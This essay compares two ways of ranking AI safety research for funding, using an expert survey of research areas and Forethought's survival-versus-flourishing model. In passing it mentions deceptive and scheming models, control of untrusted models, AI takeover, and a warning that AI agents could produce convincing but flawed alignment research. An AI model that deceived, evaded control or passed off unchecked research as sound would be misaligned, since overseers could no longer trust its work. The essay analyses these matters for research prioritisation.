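# Ranking AI safety research by the size of outcomes or by marginal tractability

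## Two ways to rank research, and when they agree

AI safety research is work meant to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It includes mathematics, experiments on current models, and tests of what a model could help a malicious user do. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for this research, but none of them can pay for all of it, so each must choose what to fund first. A funder can rank problems by how much is at stake in each, or rank particular pieces of work by how much the next dollar would achieve.

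Suppose a funder has $1 million and two proposals. One team wants to study how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. The other wants to build better tests of whether a model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The control team looks like the clear choice if the funder ranks by the size of outcomes, because humanity could lose its whole future if it lost control of such systems, and even a terrible pandemic probably would not do that much damage. A funder who accepts all of this could still find the testing team the clear choice when ranking by what the $1 million would achieve. That team has a lab and a plan and would finish something useful within a year, while the control team would be one more group in a hard field that already gets $50 million a year.

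*Outcome-level framing* means setting priorities by how much value is at stake in a problem or in how the future turns out. *Marginal-tractability framing* means setting priorities by how much progress additional resources would produce on a specific piece of work. The marginal value of a grant is the good done by the next dollar, as opposed to the average dollar. A funder who does the whole calculation gets the same answer from either starting point, so it is not obvious whether, or how much, the choice of framing changes which research gets money.

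### The three-factor identity

The calculation splits the good done by an extra dollar into three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first ratio is *scale*, or importance, which is the good that would come from solving the problem or some stated share of it. The second is *tractability*, the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. The third is *neglectedness*, the proportional increase in resources that one more dollar provides, which is larger for problems that get less money. When the three ratios are multiplied, "share of the problem solved" and "proportional increase in resources" cancel, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The result is the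 good done per extra dollar.

Suppose that solving the control problem is worth 1,000 units of good and solving the testing problem is worth 100. A $1 million grant would increase the control field's annual funding of $50 million by 2% and the testing field's $10 million by 10%. Suppose also that tractability is 0.1 for control and 0.3 for testing, which means that a 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of the first problem and 0.3% of the second. The control grant then does 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2 units of good, and the testing grant does 100 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 3. A funder who starts from the stakes takes the value of solving each problem and multiplies it by the share the grant would solve. A funder who starts from the work estimates that share first and then multiplies it by the value, which gives the same results.

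The middle units cancel only if they mean the same thing each time they appear. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, warns that measuring scale for one definition of a problem and neglectedness for another throws off the result. Narrow problems also tend to rank above broad ones. Malaria, for instance, offers better opportunities than most of global health, so it gets a higher score on its own than the whole field does. 80,000 Hours points out that a motivated person could move a problem up or down the ranking just by redefining it.

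How scale should be measured depends on the project. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* uses cash transfers to poor households as its example. For someone inventing a new kind of aid, the relevant scale is the size of the whole problem the invention might help solve. For someone expanding an existing program, it is how badly off each recipient is, and the number of other poor people in the world hardly matters. AI safety includes both kinds of work, and a funder who judges a routine testing project by the size of the whole catastrophe it relates to is using the wrong measure.

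### Where the framework came from

The informal version grew out of a complaint about how foundations choose causes. Open Philanthropy's *Strategic Cause Selection* dates from 2012, when the funder was still GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. (It later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving.) The post described most large foundations as choosing their causes "from the heart", with no systematic review. Its own criteria for a good cause included a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be, and a shortage of other people able to close that gap, but did not separately include how easy the gap would be to close. Tractability appeared a year later, when GiveWell (2013) said it was looking for causes where philanthropic funding was unusually low relative to "the importance, tractability, and opportunities" around the problem.

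In May 2014 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, set out the three criteria as importance, tractability and crowdedness in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*. He acknowledged that judging a policy area's importance requires some idea of what a victory there would look like, and therefore some sense of what is possible. Tractability also depends partly on crowdedness, since gaps in the existing effort are a reason to hope that a newcomer could change things. Because all three criteria were so imprecise, he did not multiply them, and GiveWell Labs would instead look for causes that stood out clearly on one criterion and held up reasonably well on the other two.

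A week later Karnofsky, in *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas*, published the results as separate lists. Criminal justice reform led the causes with outstanding tractability. Labor mobility (letting people move from poorer to richer countries for work) and macroeconomic policy led those with outstanding importance. Zoning reform and organ donation stood out for how few people were working on them. The same staff, using the same research, therefore ranked different causes first depending on the criterion. This suggests that framing affects rankings, but it isn't a clean test, because Karnofsky also considered the other criteria when ordering each list.

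Owen Cotton-Barratt derived the algebra in a December 2014 essay on research problems of unknown difficulty, written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Suppose that *z* is total spending on a problem so far, that one more dollar adds *k*/*z* to the chance of solving it this year, and that having the solution a year sooner is worth *B*. The dollar is then worth *kB*/*z*. Cotton-Barratt noticed that *B* is scale, 1/*z* is neglectedness and *k* is tractability, and was somewhat reassured to have reached the three factors without aiming for them. A 2016 talk by Cotton-Barratt, *Prospecting for Gold*, gave the general form of the identity, in which the value of a little extra work is multiplied by terms that cancel. In that version, tractability is an elasticity, meaning a ratio between proportional changes. 80,000 Hours made a similar change in February 2017. According to *Changes to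 how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the group dropped its qualitative score for solvability and began asking what percentage of a problem a doubling of resources would solve.

Open Philanthropy, the funder that introduced the three factors, treats them as "additional proxies for estimating expected cost-effectiveness", for use where a direct estimate is hard to make (Oehlsen, 2024, *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*). It also aims to equalize marginal returns by moving money until the last dollar does as much good in one place as in any other.

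### Why returns might be logarithmic

Applying that second rule requires knowing how fast returns fall as money comes in. If scale *S* and tractability *t* stay fixed while the resources *R* grow, the identity implies that the next dollar does *S*·*t*/*R* of good. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows that adding up the good done by all the dollars gives *S*·*t*·ln(*R*) plus a constant. Under these *logarithmic returns*, each doubling of resources does the same amount of good, so going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $50 million to $100 million. Logarithmic returns are a strong form of diminishing returns, the fall in marginal value as more money goes to the same thing.

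There is some reason to think research behaves like this. Cotton-Barratt argued for a "law of logarithmic returns" in fields with many unrelated problems, where people solve the easiest ones first. Nicholas Rescher had reached the same curve in 1978 by observing that first-rate discoveries accumulate at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern. Cotton-Barratt called it a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, and expected returns to be higher than it predicts at the very start of a field's life and lower near the end. Large parts of AI safety are young, so the curve may understate the returns to early funding there.

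*Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 modeled GiveWell's returns with a curve on which marginal value falls more slowly. Doubling the money cuts the value of the next dollar by about 23% on that curve, compared with half on a logarithmic one.

The logarithm is also the best argument for not worrying much about tractability. In Cotton-Barratt's model, *k* equals *p*/ln(*y*/*z*), where *z* is spending so far and *p* is the chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches *y*. If *y* is 100 times *z*, the logarithm is 4.6. If *y* is a million times *z*, it is 13.8. A 10,000-fold disagreement about the total spending needed therefore changes tractability only threefold, provided that a solution is possible at all. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from Forethought,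 a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, similarly argues that a problem ten times less tractable than a typical one would need about 1,000 times the resources for 10% progress, so problems that seem at all tractable often fall within a hundredfold range.

A hundredfold range in tractability is large, and the argument for ignoring it is that scale can vary by far more. The scoring tables in 80,000 Hours' framework span eight orders of magnitude for scale and four for solvability. When a funder compares AI safety with, say, red tape for schoolteachers, differences in scale may well outweigh everything else. Within AI safety, many areas bear on the same few catastrophes, so differences in scale could be much smaller, and leaving out tractability could distort the ranking more.

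### Three areas and $100 million

An example with three invented research areas shows roughly how much is lost. Scale (*S*) is the good done by solving one tenth of an area's problem, and tractability (*t*) is also measured in tenths, which keeps the figures within the range where the curve makes sense. Each area's returns are *S*·*t*·ln(*R*), with *R* in millions of dollars, and for now nobody else funds any of them.

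Money should move from one area to another as long as it would do more good there. It should stop moving when *S*·*t*/*R* is equal across all areas, which happens when each area's money is proportional to *S* × *t*. This product is 6 for area A, 9 for B and 6 for C, for a total of 21, so A should get 6/21 of the budget, B 9/21 and C 6/21.

| | Scale | Tractability | S × t | Best split | Split by scale alone | Split by tractability alone |
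|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 60 | 0.1 | 6 | $28.6M | $60M | $10M |
| Area B | 30 | 0.3 | 9 | $42.9M | $30M | $30M |
| Area C | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | $28.6M | $10M | $60M |
| Total good | | | | 74.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |

Splitting the budget by scale alone or by tractability alone loses about 5 units of good compared with the best split. Multiplying the whole budget by some factor adds 21 times the natural logarithm of that factor, so making up the 5.06 units takes a budget e^(5.06/21), or 1.27, times as large. Either rule therefore needs about $127 million to do as much good as the best split does with $100 million.

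Comparing marginal values shows which areas get too much money and which get too little. Under the best split, the next $1 million does 0.21 units of good in every area. That common level is the *funding bar*, the lowest marginal value at which the funder will still make a grant. (Real funders use one. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* puts the bar for most of its global health work at averting the loss of a year of healthy life for around $50.) Under the split by scale, the next $1 million does 0.1 units in A, 0.3 in B and 0.6 in C, which are the tractability figures. Under the split by tractability, it does 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in proportion to scale. In both cases, marginal value still varies with the factor the funder ignored.

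These results depend heavily on scale and tractability ranking the three areas in opposite orders. If tractability were the same in all three, splitting by scale would be the best split. With the numbers as they are, a funder who ignored both factors and gave each area a third would need only 2% more money to match the best split, much less extra than splitting by scale or by tractability alone would require. The results also depend on the shape of the curve. On the slower-falling curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell, with the weights still at 6, 9 and 6, area B's best share rises from 43% to about 60%, and the penalty for splitting by scale drops from 27% to about 15%. The 27% is therefore an illustration that ignoring a factor that varies sixfold can waste a noticeable part of a budget, though not most of it, rather than an estimate for AI safety.

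### When other funders are already there

In practice, other funders usually pay for part of the work. Suppose they put $20 million into area A and nothing into the other two. The best *total* for each area is still proportional to *S* × *t*, but the combined budget is now $120 million, and A's share of it is $34.3 million. The funder therefore gives A only $14.3 million, half of what it gave before. Once the others put in $40 million or more, the funder should give A nothing and split its $100 million between B and C, 60 to 40, even though A is as important as before, with six times the scale of C.

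Cotton-Barratt distinguishes *absolute priority*, which is how much the world as a whole should spend on something, from *marginal priority*, which is how valuable a bit more spending would be, given what everyone spends now. If there are two seams of gold, the first miner might go to the small one, where the gold lies on the surface, and the next ten to the big one. Which seam has the higher priority depends on which miner is choosing. Many arguments about whether an AI safety agenda is "a priority" may come from one person meaning absolute priority and another meaning marginal priority.

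Low funding can also be a warning. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that other funders may stay away because they know something about a cause's importance or tractability. A funder who treats every neglected field as an opportunity will sometimes fund work that others had good reason to avoid.

### Five ways the framings come apart

If both framings give the same number when a funder completes the calculation, any difference must come from an incomplete calculation or from cases that the simple version doesn't fit.

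- A factor gets left out. This is the three-area example: a funder ranks by stakes and never gets round to tractability, or ranks by likely progress and never asks what the progress is worth.
- Returns have a threshold. If a project needs a $5 million computing cluster, the first million may buy nothing, and the next dollar looks worthless even when the full sum would buy a great deal. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have since replaced neglectedness with a factor called leverage, which, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, extends the approach to constant or increasing returns. Drawing a whole curve of marginal value for each project, not just a single figure, also helps.
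- Areas depend on each other. If the value of the future is the chance of surviving multiplied by how well things go afterwards, progress on either one changes the scale of the other, and ranking them separately misses that.
- Estimates are noisy. Whoever picks the top of a noisy list tends to pick an overestimate (the "optimizer's curse"), and some factors are noisier than others. Karnofsky considered the possibility that "What's most knowable is which policy areas have the highest stakes", in which case a funder might reasonably lean on scale and distrust the rest.
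- Some options never reach the list. Funders often rank broad causes first and look for projects only inside the winners. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* describes this two-step method, which can pass over an outstanding project in a cause that ranked low.

### What would count as evidence

Most reasons for changing a budget have nothing to do with framing. According to Open Philanthropy's review of 2024, for example, its staff had long believed that economic growth was central to improving the lives of people in extreme poverty, but for years they had no program for it because they doubted that a philanthropist could find concrete ways to help on the margin. After some exploratory grants showed early promise, they set up a program to give at least $30 million over three years. They had changed their estimate of tractability, not their view of the cause's importance,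 so a funder multiplying all three factors would have made the same decision at the same time.

We can show that the framing itself changed a budget only if the split changes while the options, the facts and the estimates of each factor stay the same. The cleanest test is an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of a group of grantmakers reads about what is at stake in each option, the other half reads about what the next dollar would buy, and both divide the same sum. A funder that changes its ranking rule on a known date but keeps its published scores for each area the same would also provide decent evidence. Comparing two funders with different rules and portfolios provides much weaker evidence, because they may also disagree about the facts or answer to different donors.

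Framing could also act more slowly, by influencing what a funder investigates. GiveWell observed in 2013 that committing to a cause can be necessary before good projects in it turn up, so a lack of projects ready for funding doesn't prove that there is no room for more money. A funder who starts from the stakes might enter a large, unpromising field, spend two years there and come out with a higher estimate of its tractability, while one who starts from marginal tractability might never look. Their budgets would then differ because their starting points led them to different information. A half-hour experiment can't detect this effect. In a funder's own records, it would look like ordinary learning unless the records also show why the funder investigated the field.

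## Fifty-three experts rate 105 AI research areas

To find out how much the ranking rule matters, a funder needs importance and tractability scores for the same work from the same survey. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, collected both for 105 areas of technical AI safety research. Several of the team work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The team invited 515 researchers, many of whom had published in the listed areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated the areas in them, producing 546 assessments, or about five per area.

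Respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that resolving a sub-area's core challenges and implementing the resulting solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, with severe harm defined as "loss of >100 lives or >$10 billion in economic impact". The tractability statement was that spending about $10 million more on a sub-area over two years would produce "significant, measurable advancements" on its main problems.

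O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a *promise score*, with a maximum of 25. They excluded the 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, which left 76. This removed every area in fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. These areas are missing because few experts rated them, not because they scored low.

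The importance question is about solving a whole area and putting the solution to use, while the tractability question is about the next $10 million. Because that sum is fixed, the tractability question covers both tractability and neglectedness in the three-factor identity. A funder who multiplied the promise score by a separate neglectedness score would therefore count neglectedness twice.

The middle units don't cancel, though, because the survey has no question about the share of an area that $10 million would solve. "Significant, measurable advancements" could mean solving 1% of a large problem or half of a small one.

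### Ranking the same scores three ways

The full table of 76 areas is public, so anyone can re-sort it. Ten areas average 4.57 or more for importance, and the next three average 4.50. Only five of those ten are also in the top ten by promise score. The top ten by tractability shares seven areas with the promise list and four with the importance list.

The table below lists the 18 areas that rank in the top ten on at least one measure. An equals sign marks a tie, and promise ranks follow the published order.

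| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank by importance | Rank by tractability | Rank by promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 1= | 2= | 1 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 | 4.33 | 5= | 1 | 2 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 5= | 10 | 4 |
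| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | 11= | 2= | 5 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16= | 2= | 6 |
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 14= | 12 | 7 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 7= | 14= | 8 |
| Quantifying cyber threats | 4.25 | 4.25 | 19= | 2= | 9 |
| Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 11= | 14= | 10 |
| Safety of multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | 7= | 19= | 11 |
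| Mechanistic understanding of model reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 1= | 38= | 12 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 30= | 2= | 15 |
| Transparency and communication between agents | 4.00 | 4.25 | 30= | 2= | 16 |
| Evaluating which values a model holds | 3.75 | 4.25 | 46= | 2= | 21 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7= | 46= | 23 |
| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 7= | 63= | 41 |
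| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 3= | 71= | 44 |

The areas whose ranks differ most between importance and promise are in security. *Access control*, which limits who and what can reach a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), ties for third on importance but ranks 44th on promise. *Supply chain integrity*, which checks where hardware and software components come from, ranks 41st on promise. *Confidential computing*, which runs models inside sealed hardware so outsiders can't read the weights, ranks 23rd on promise.

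Suppose a fund backs ten areas and switches from choosing them by promise to choosing them by importance. It adds those three, plus the mechanistic study of how models reason and the safety of multi-agent interactions. It drops cyber evaluations, detecting hidden capabilities, multi-agent metrics, quantifying cyber threats and conflicting values. The five new areas average 4.69 for importance and 3.31 for tractability, against 4.41 and 4.18 for the five they replace. The fund therefore gains about 0.3 points of importance and loses about 0.9 points of tractability.

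Switching from promise to tractability changes the fund's choices less. It drops two multi-agent areas (metrics and security) and work on conflicting values, and adds control of untrusted models, communication between agents and evaluation of models' values. The two rankings are similar at the top because the experts rated so many areas as important. Forty of the 76 areas average at least 4 for importance, so their importance scores differ by a factor of 1.25 at most. Tractability scores for the same forty range from 2.75 to 4.33, a factor of almost 1.6, so tractability mostly determines how they rank on promise.

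If a fund makes ten equal grants to the top-scoring areas, switching from importance to promise scores moves half its budget. The same switch moves only 5% to 6% if the fund splits its money across all 76 areas in proportion to their scores, which would be the best split under logarithmic returns if the scores were real quantities. Much of the 50% shift therefore comes from funding only ten areas.

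O'Brien and colleagues also published a list of the 15 most promising areas. They said they had kept only areas that average at least 4 on both questions, but the list is the first 15 rows of the full table, and two of those areas fall short. The safety of multi-agent interactions (11th) and the mechanistic study of reasoning (12th) score 3.86 and 3.50 for tractability. Exactly 15 areas do pass, and the two that should replace these are communication between agents (16th by promise) and pluralistic value alignment (19th), which tries to make a model accommodate several value systems at once.

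### Three or four raters per area

Twenty-nine of the 76 importance averages are based on ratings from only three or four people, including those for six of the top ten areas by promise. All three people who rated the importance of forecasting new abilities gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, it would have ranked third instead of first. Four people rated the tractability of access control, and one extra point from one of them would have moved it from 44th to 34th.

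Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, calculated how many reviewers are needed to distinguish grant applications rated on a 1-to-5 scale. Their formula is *n* = (1.96 × σ ÷ *L*)², where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and *L* is the desired precision. If σ is 1, four reviewers can distinguish only applications at least one point apart, and a precision of 0.1 requires 384 reviewers. The areas ranked tenth and eleventh on importance in the AI survey are 0.07 apart, so distinguishing them with the same σ would require more than 700 reviewers.

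That standard may be too strict. The estimate of σ came from undergraduates scoring ideas for short films, and the AI experts agreed more closely than that on some areas, such as agent monitoring. A funder also needs a good set of areas more than an exact ranking. Snell (2015), in *Menage a Quoi?*, resampled reviews from a postdoctoral fellowship competition and concluded that five reviewers per application was the practical optimum, because adding more improved the results little. The 29 areas each had fewer than five raters, which is too few even by this standard.

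The closest comparison is with health research. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) drew random samples of different sizes from 91 experts who had scored 205 research ideas on newborn health. With 15 scorers, a typical sample's top 20 included 12 of the full panel's top 20 ideas. With 55 scorers it included 15, and larger samples hardly improved on that. The AI survey had 53 respondents, but no area had more than 16 ratings on either question.

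The AI experts chose which categories to rate, whereas the newborn health panel worked through one common list. Comparing two AI research areas therefore often means comparing two groups of people, and adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't fix this. All seven areas of hardware security have seven importance ratings each, probably from the same seven people. If those seven were harsh raters, the whole category would rank lower. Groups can differ considerably. In the newborn health exercise, experts based in low- and middle-income countries gave a median total score of 72 out of 100, and those in high-income countries gave 57. Ratings could also be too high, since people who publish in an area have reasons to favor it. Because responses were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this.

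The widest gaps still probably reflect real differences of opinion. Access control scores 1.5 points below cyber evaluations on tractability, a larger gap than chance would usually produce with four raters each. The order within the top ten is much less reliable.

### Multiplying agreement

The ratings are *ordinal*, meaning they put answers in order without a fixed distance between them. In an example from *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a doctor rates patients' improvement from 1 to 5, and a 4 is better than a 2 without being twice as good. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that adding or multiplying such ratings is meaningless. PTCOG (2026), a group of particle therapy specialists, adds that even averaging several raters' scores isn't justified.

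Engineers have argued about this for years, because many of them rate a hazard's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, which gives the same grid of products as the promise score. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, showed that two hazards with the same product can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

The ranking can also be backwards. Krisper repeats an example of two fuel leaks graded under an American military standard. A leak of one ounce five times an hour gets a medium rating and a leak of ten pounds once a week gets a high one, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that such tables can do worse than random choice when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. The AI survey doesn't have that problem, because importance and tractability have a positive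 correlation of about 0.5 across its 76 areas.

A five-point scale loses more information about importance than about tractability. An expert can strongly agree with the importance statement, which counts as a 5, whether they think an area would prevent an accident that kills a thousand people or prevent human extinction. One rating can be at most five times another, whereas 80,000 Hours' tables allow for eight orders of magnitude in scale. The importance ratings therefore don't help a funder who cares most about extinction tell the top areas apart.

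We can roughly gauge the damage by inventing values for the steps on each scale. Suppose first that a point on either scale multiplies the good done by the same factor. The ranking then depends on the sum of the two averages. This gives the same top eight areas as the promise score, so multiplying the averages instead of adding them does little harm here.

If each point of importance means ten times as much good and each point of tractability only twice as much progress, access control rises from 44th to 14th, supply chain integrity from 41st to 19th, and the mechanistic study of reasoning from 12th to second. If a point of importance means a hundred times as much good, access control rises to seventh. Nobody knows the right factors, and respondents may not have had any in mind. But the promise score treats a point of importance much like a point of tractability, and the low rank of the security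 areas depends on that choice.

### What $10 million can't show

An expert who believes access control needs $100 million and five years should disagree that $10 million over two years would achieve much. The resulting low score looks the same as the score for a hopeless area. Every tractability rating has this threshold problem because the question fixes the sum and the deadline.

O'Brien and colleagues chose the wording to capture "the value of near-term marginal contributions" rather than that of "grand-challenge" bets, and they acknowledged that this puts slow or expensive research at a disadvantage. They therefore published a second list of nine areas that scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability. Access control ranks first, followed by supply chain integrity. For the first two years, they recommended grants below $10 million for work such as evaluations of dangerous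 capabilities. For years two to five, they recommended larger coordinated security programs, which they suggested governments could fund.

A funder who follows all of this advice funds a broader range of areas than the promise ranking alone would suggest. A fund that picks ten areas by promise leaves out five that it would have picked by importance. Four of those are on the second list, and the fifth, the safety of multi-agent interactions, is 11th on the first list. In this survey, then, the choice of ranking mostly affects when an area gets funded and by whom, and has little effect on whether it deserves funding.

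That still matters a lot if the larger funder never appears. Ten foundations with $10 million each could all be right to skip access control, but together they would leave a $100 million program unfunded.

Lack of money may not be the only obstacle. The experts rated importance on the assumption that somebody would implement the solution, and for access control that is usually the company that owns the model. A philanthropist can pay for a better design but can't install it. Some of the low tractability ratings in security may reflect this limit, which a bigger budget wouldn't remove. The published scores don't show whether a low rating is due to a lack of money or to this dependence on the company.

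### What AI agents have changed

The survey closed in March 2025, when people did most research work. Five of the 31 respondents who favored work on dangerous capabilities wrote that the main bottleneck was a lack of money to pay top talent. Some kinds of research labor have since become much cheaper.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each behavior. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model on one chip, and saw the model's score on several public benchmarks. It could repeat this process for up to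 48 hours. The best methods significantly reduced all ten behaviors. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviors, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the researchers. The comparison was uneven because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150.

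Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, plus computing. An earlier Anthropic project cost $22 per agent-hour, including the cost of training models. The survey's $10 million would buy about 67,000 hours of human work at $150 an hour, or about 450,000 agent-hours at $22.

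Little of the survey's table corresponds directly to these results. Jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads) form one area, which ranked 51st with 3.75 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. If experts now raised its tractability by one point, it would tie for 21st, and a perfect 5 would bring it only to sixth. Social bias and privacy, two more of the ten behaviors, belong to categories that had too few ratings to rank. The survey's deception area covers measuring deception, while the agents worked on reducing it.

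The more important change may be that the areas now differ more in tractability. In early 2025 the experts gave the same tractability rating, 3.25, to defending against jailbreaks and to *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows but doesn't say. Agents can now make progress easily on jailbreak defense, because they can use a benchmark to check whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of work that is hard to supervise, and they warn that their results may not carry over to such work.

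Automating that kind of research could even do harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that agents could produce convincing research with critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next model was safe. Extra agent-hours would produce more of this research without making it easier to check.

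A funder who ranks by marginal tractability could easily make a mistake by moving money toward whatever agents can measure. If an AI company can fix a well-understood failure for a few thousand dollars, it will probably do so anyway, and another $10 million from a foundation would add little. Agents can't start on a failure that has no benchmark, and Chen and colleagues expect people to keep choosing or building the benchmarks. Cheap agents therefore make a good new test more valuable than it was in 2025, and most of the ten areas that the survey ranked as most promising were already about testing and measurement.

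## Forethought's comparison of surviving and flourishing

O'Brien and colleagues asked experts how much each research area would reduce severe harm from AI, but not how good the world would be if it avoided that harm. This could be a large omission for people who care about the very long run, because a civilization might survive for millions of years and still waste most of its potential. In August 2025, Forethought argued that improving the future we get if we survive deserves about as much priority as ensuring we survive. Forethought starts from the stakes and assigns a number to each of the three factors, but its conclusion depends mostly on tractability.

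### Bostrom's rule

Forethought argues against *Maxipok*, a rule proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under Maxipok, people who want to do impartial good should maximize the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or anything else that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Tractability still matters to a funder who follows the rule, because they have to judge which grant would reduce the risk most, but a grant's other effects don't count.

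MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, split the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. Compared with a baseline *b*, action *x* adds

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

The first term is the gain from a better chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the second is the gain from a better future afterwards. Under Maxipok, only the first matters. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make all of future civilization 5% less valuable through permanent authoritarian control. The first term is +0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the world government would do more harm than good, but someone following Maxipok would still choose it.

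Bostrom's defense is that likely futures may fall into two clusters, very good and very bad. If any decent civilization eventually gets close to the best outcome, *K* hardly varies and only *P* is worth working on. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this because an immortal dictator might never care about doing good, and rival groups might divide up the resources of space and use them well or badly. The value of the future could therefore fall anywhere between the two clusters.

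Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, suggests that people concerned with the long run should work on any event where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This is another outcome-level rule, since it selects problems by their stakes alone. One commenter objected that Maxipok is only a rule of thumb, and that its critics need to show that some other rule leads to better decisions. Another thought that the United States, China and Russia could more easily agree not to end the world than agree on which values to make permanent. The world government example shows that Maxipok can give a wrong answer, but not how often it would.

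### Deriving S × F

Forethought's model, by the philosopher Will MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, begins with a standard rule of probability:

value of the future = P(survive) × value if we survive + P(don't survive) × value if we don't

They put value on a scale from 0, for the total extinction of life from Earth, to 1, for the best feasible future. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of the futures one thinks possible. We fail to survive if, by 2100, something has all but guaranteed a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A takeover by AI systems with worthless goals would count, even if they kept some humans alive. The second half of the formula is therefore close to zero by definition, which leaves

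expected value ≈ S × F

where *S* is the probability of surviving this century and *F* is the expected value of the future if we do.

Civilization could still collapse after 2100. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can change that later risk, so it multiplies the value of every option by the same constant and doesn't affect the comparison. A reader called JackM commented on MacAskill's 2025 post launching the argument, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, that permanent safety was the real goal and a much harder one. MacAskill replied that high long-term risk reduces the value of both kinds of work by the same factor, and that any work that could lower this risk would probably look more like flourishing work.

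The model also assumes that *F* is positive. JackM pointed out that survival could be bad, for example if we create huge numbers of digital minds that suffer. If *F* were negative, raising *S* would be harmful, and the comparison would no longer be about which kind of work does more good.

### One set of beliefs, three scale ratios

Forethought's main example sets *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, which makes the expected value 8% of the best feasible future. Raising *S* by one percentage point adds 0.1 points of value, because the extra chance of survival leads to a future only 10% as good as it could be. Raising *F* by one point adds 0.8 points, because we have an 80% chance of getting that better future. Raising *F* by a point is therefore worth 8 times as much as raising *S* by a point, which is the ratio *S*/*F*.

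MacAskill and Trammell prefer to measure progress as a share of each shortfall. *S* is 20 points below its ceiling and *F* is 90 points below. Removing 1% of the shortfall in *S* adds 0.2 points to *S* and 0.02 points of value. Removing 1% of the shortfall in *F* adds 0.9 points to *F* and 0.72 points of value, which is 36 times the value gained from *S*. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) gets the same ratio by comparing complete solutions. Ending all existential risk would gain 2% of the value of the best future, and perfecting the future we get if we survive would gain 72%. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as ending all existential risk.

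| S | F | A point of F compared with a point of S | 1% of F's shortfall compared with 1% of S's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

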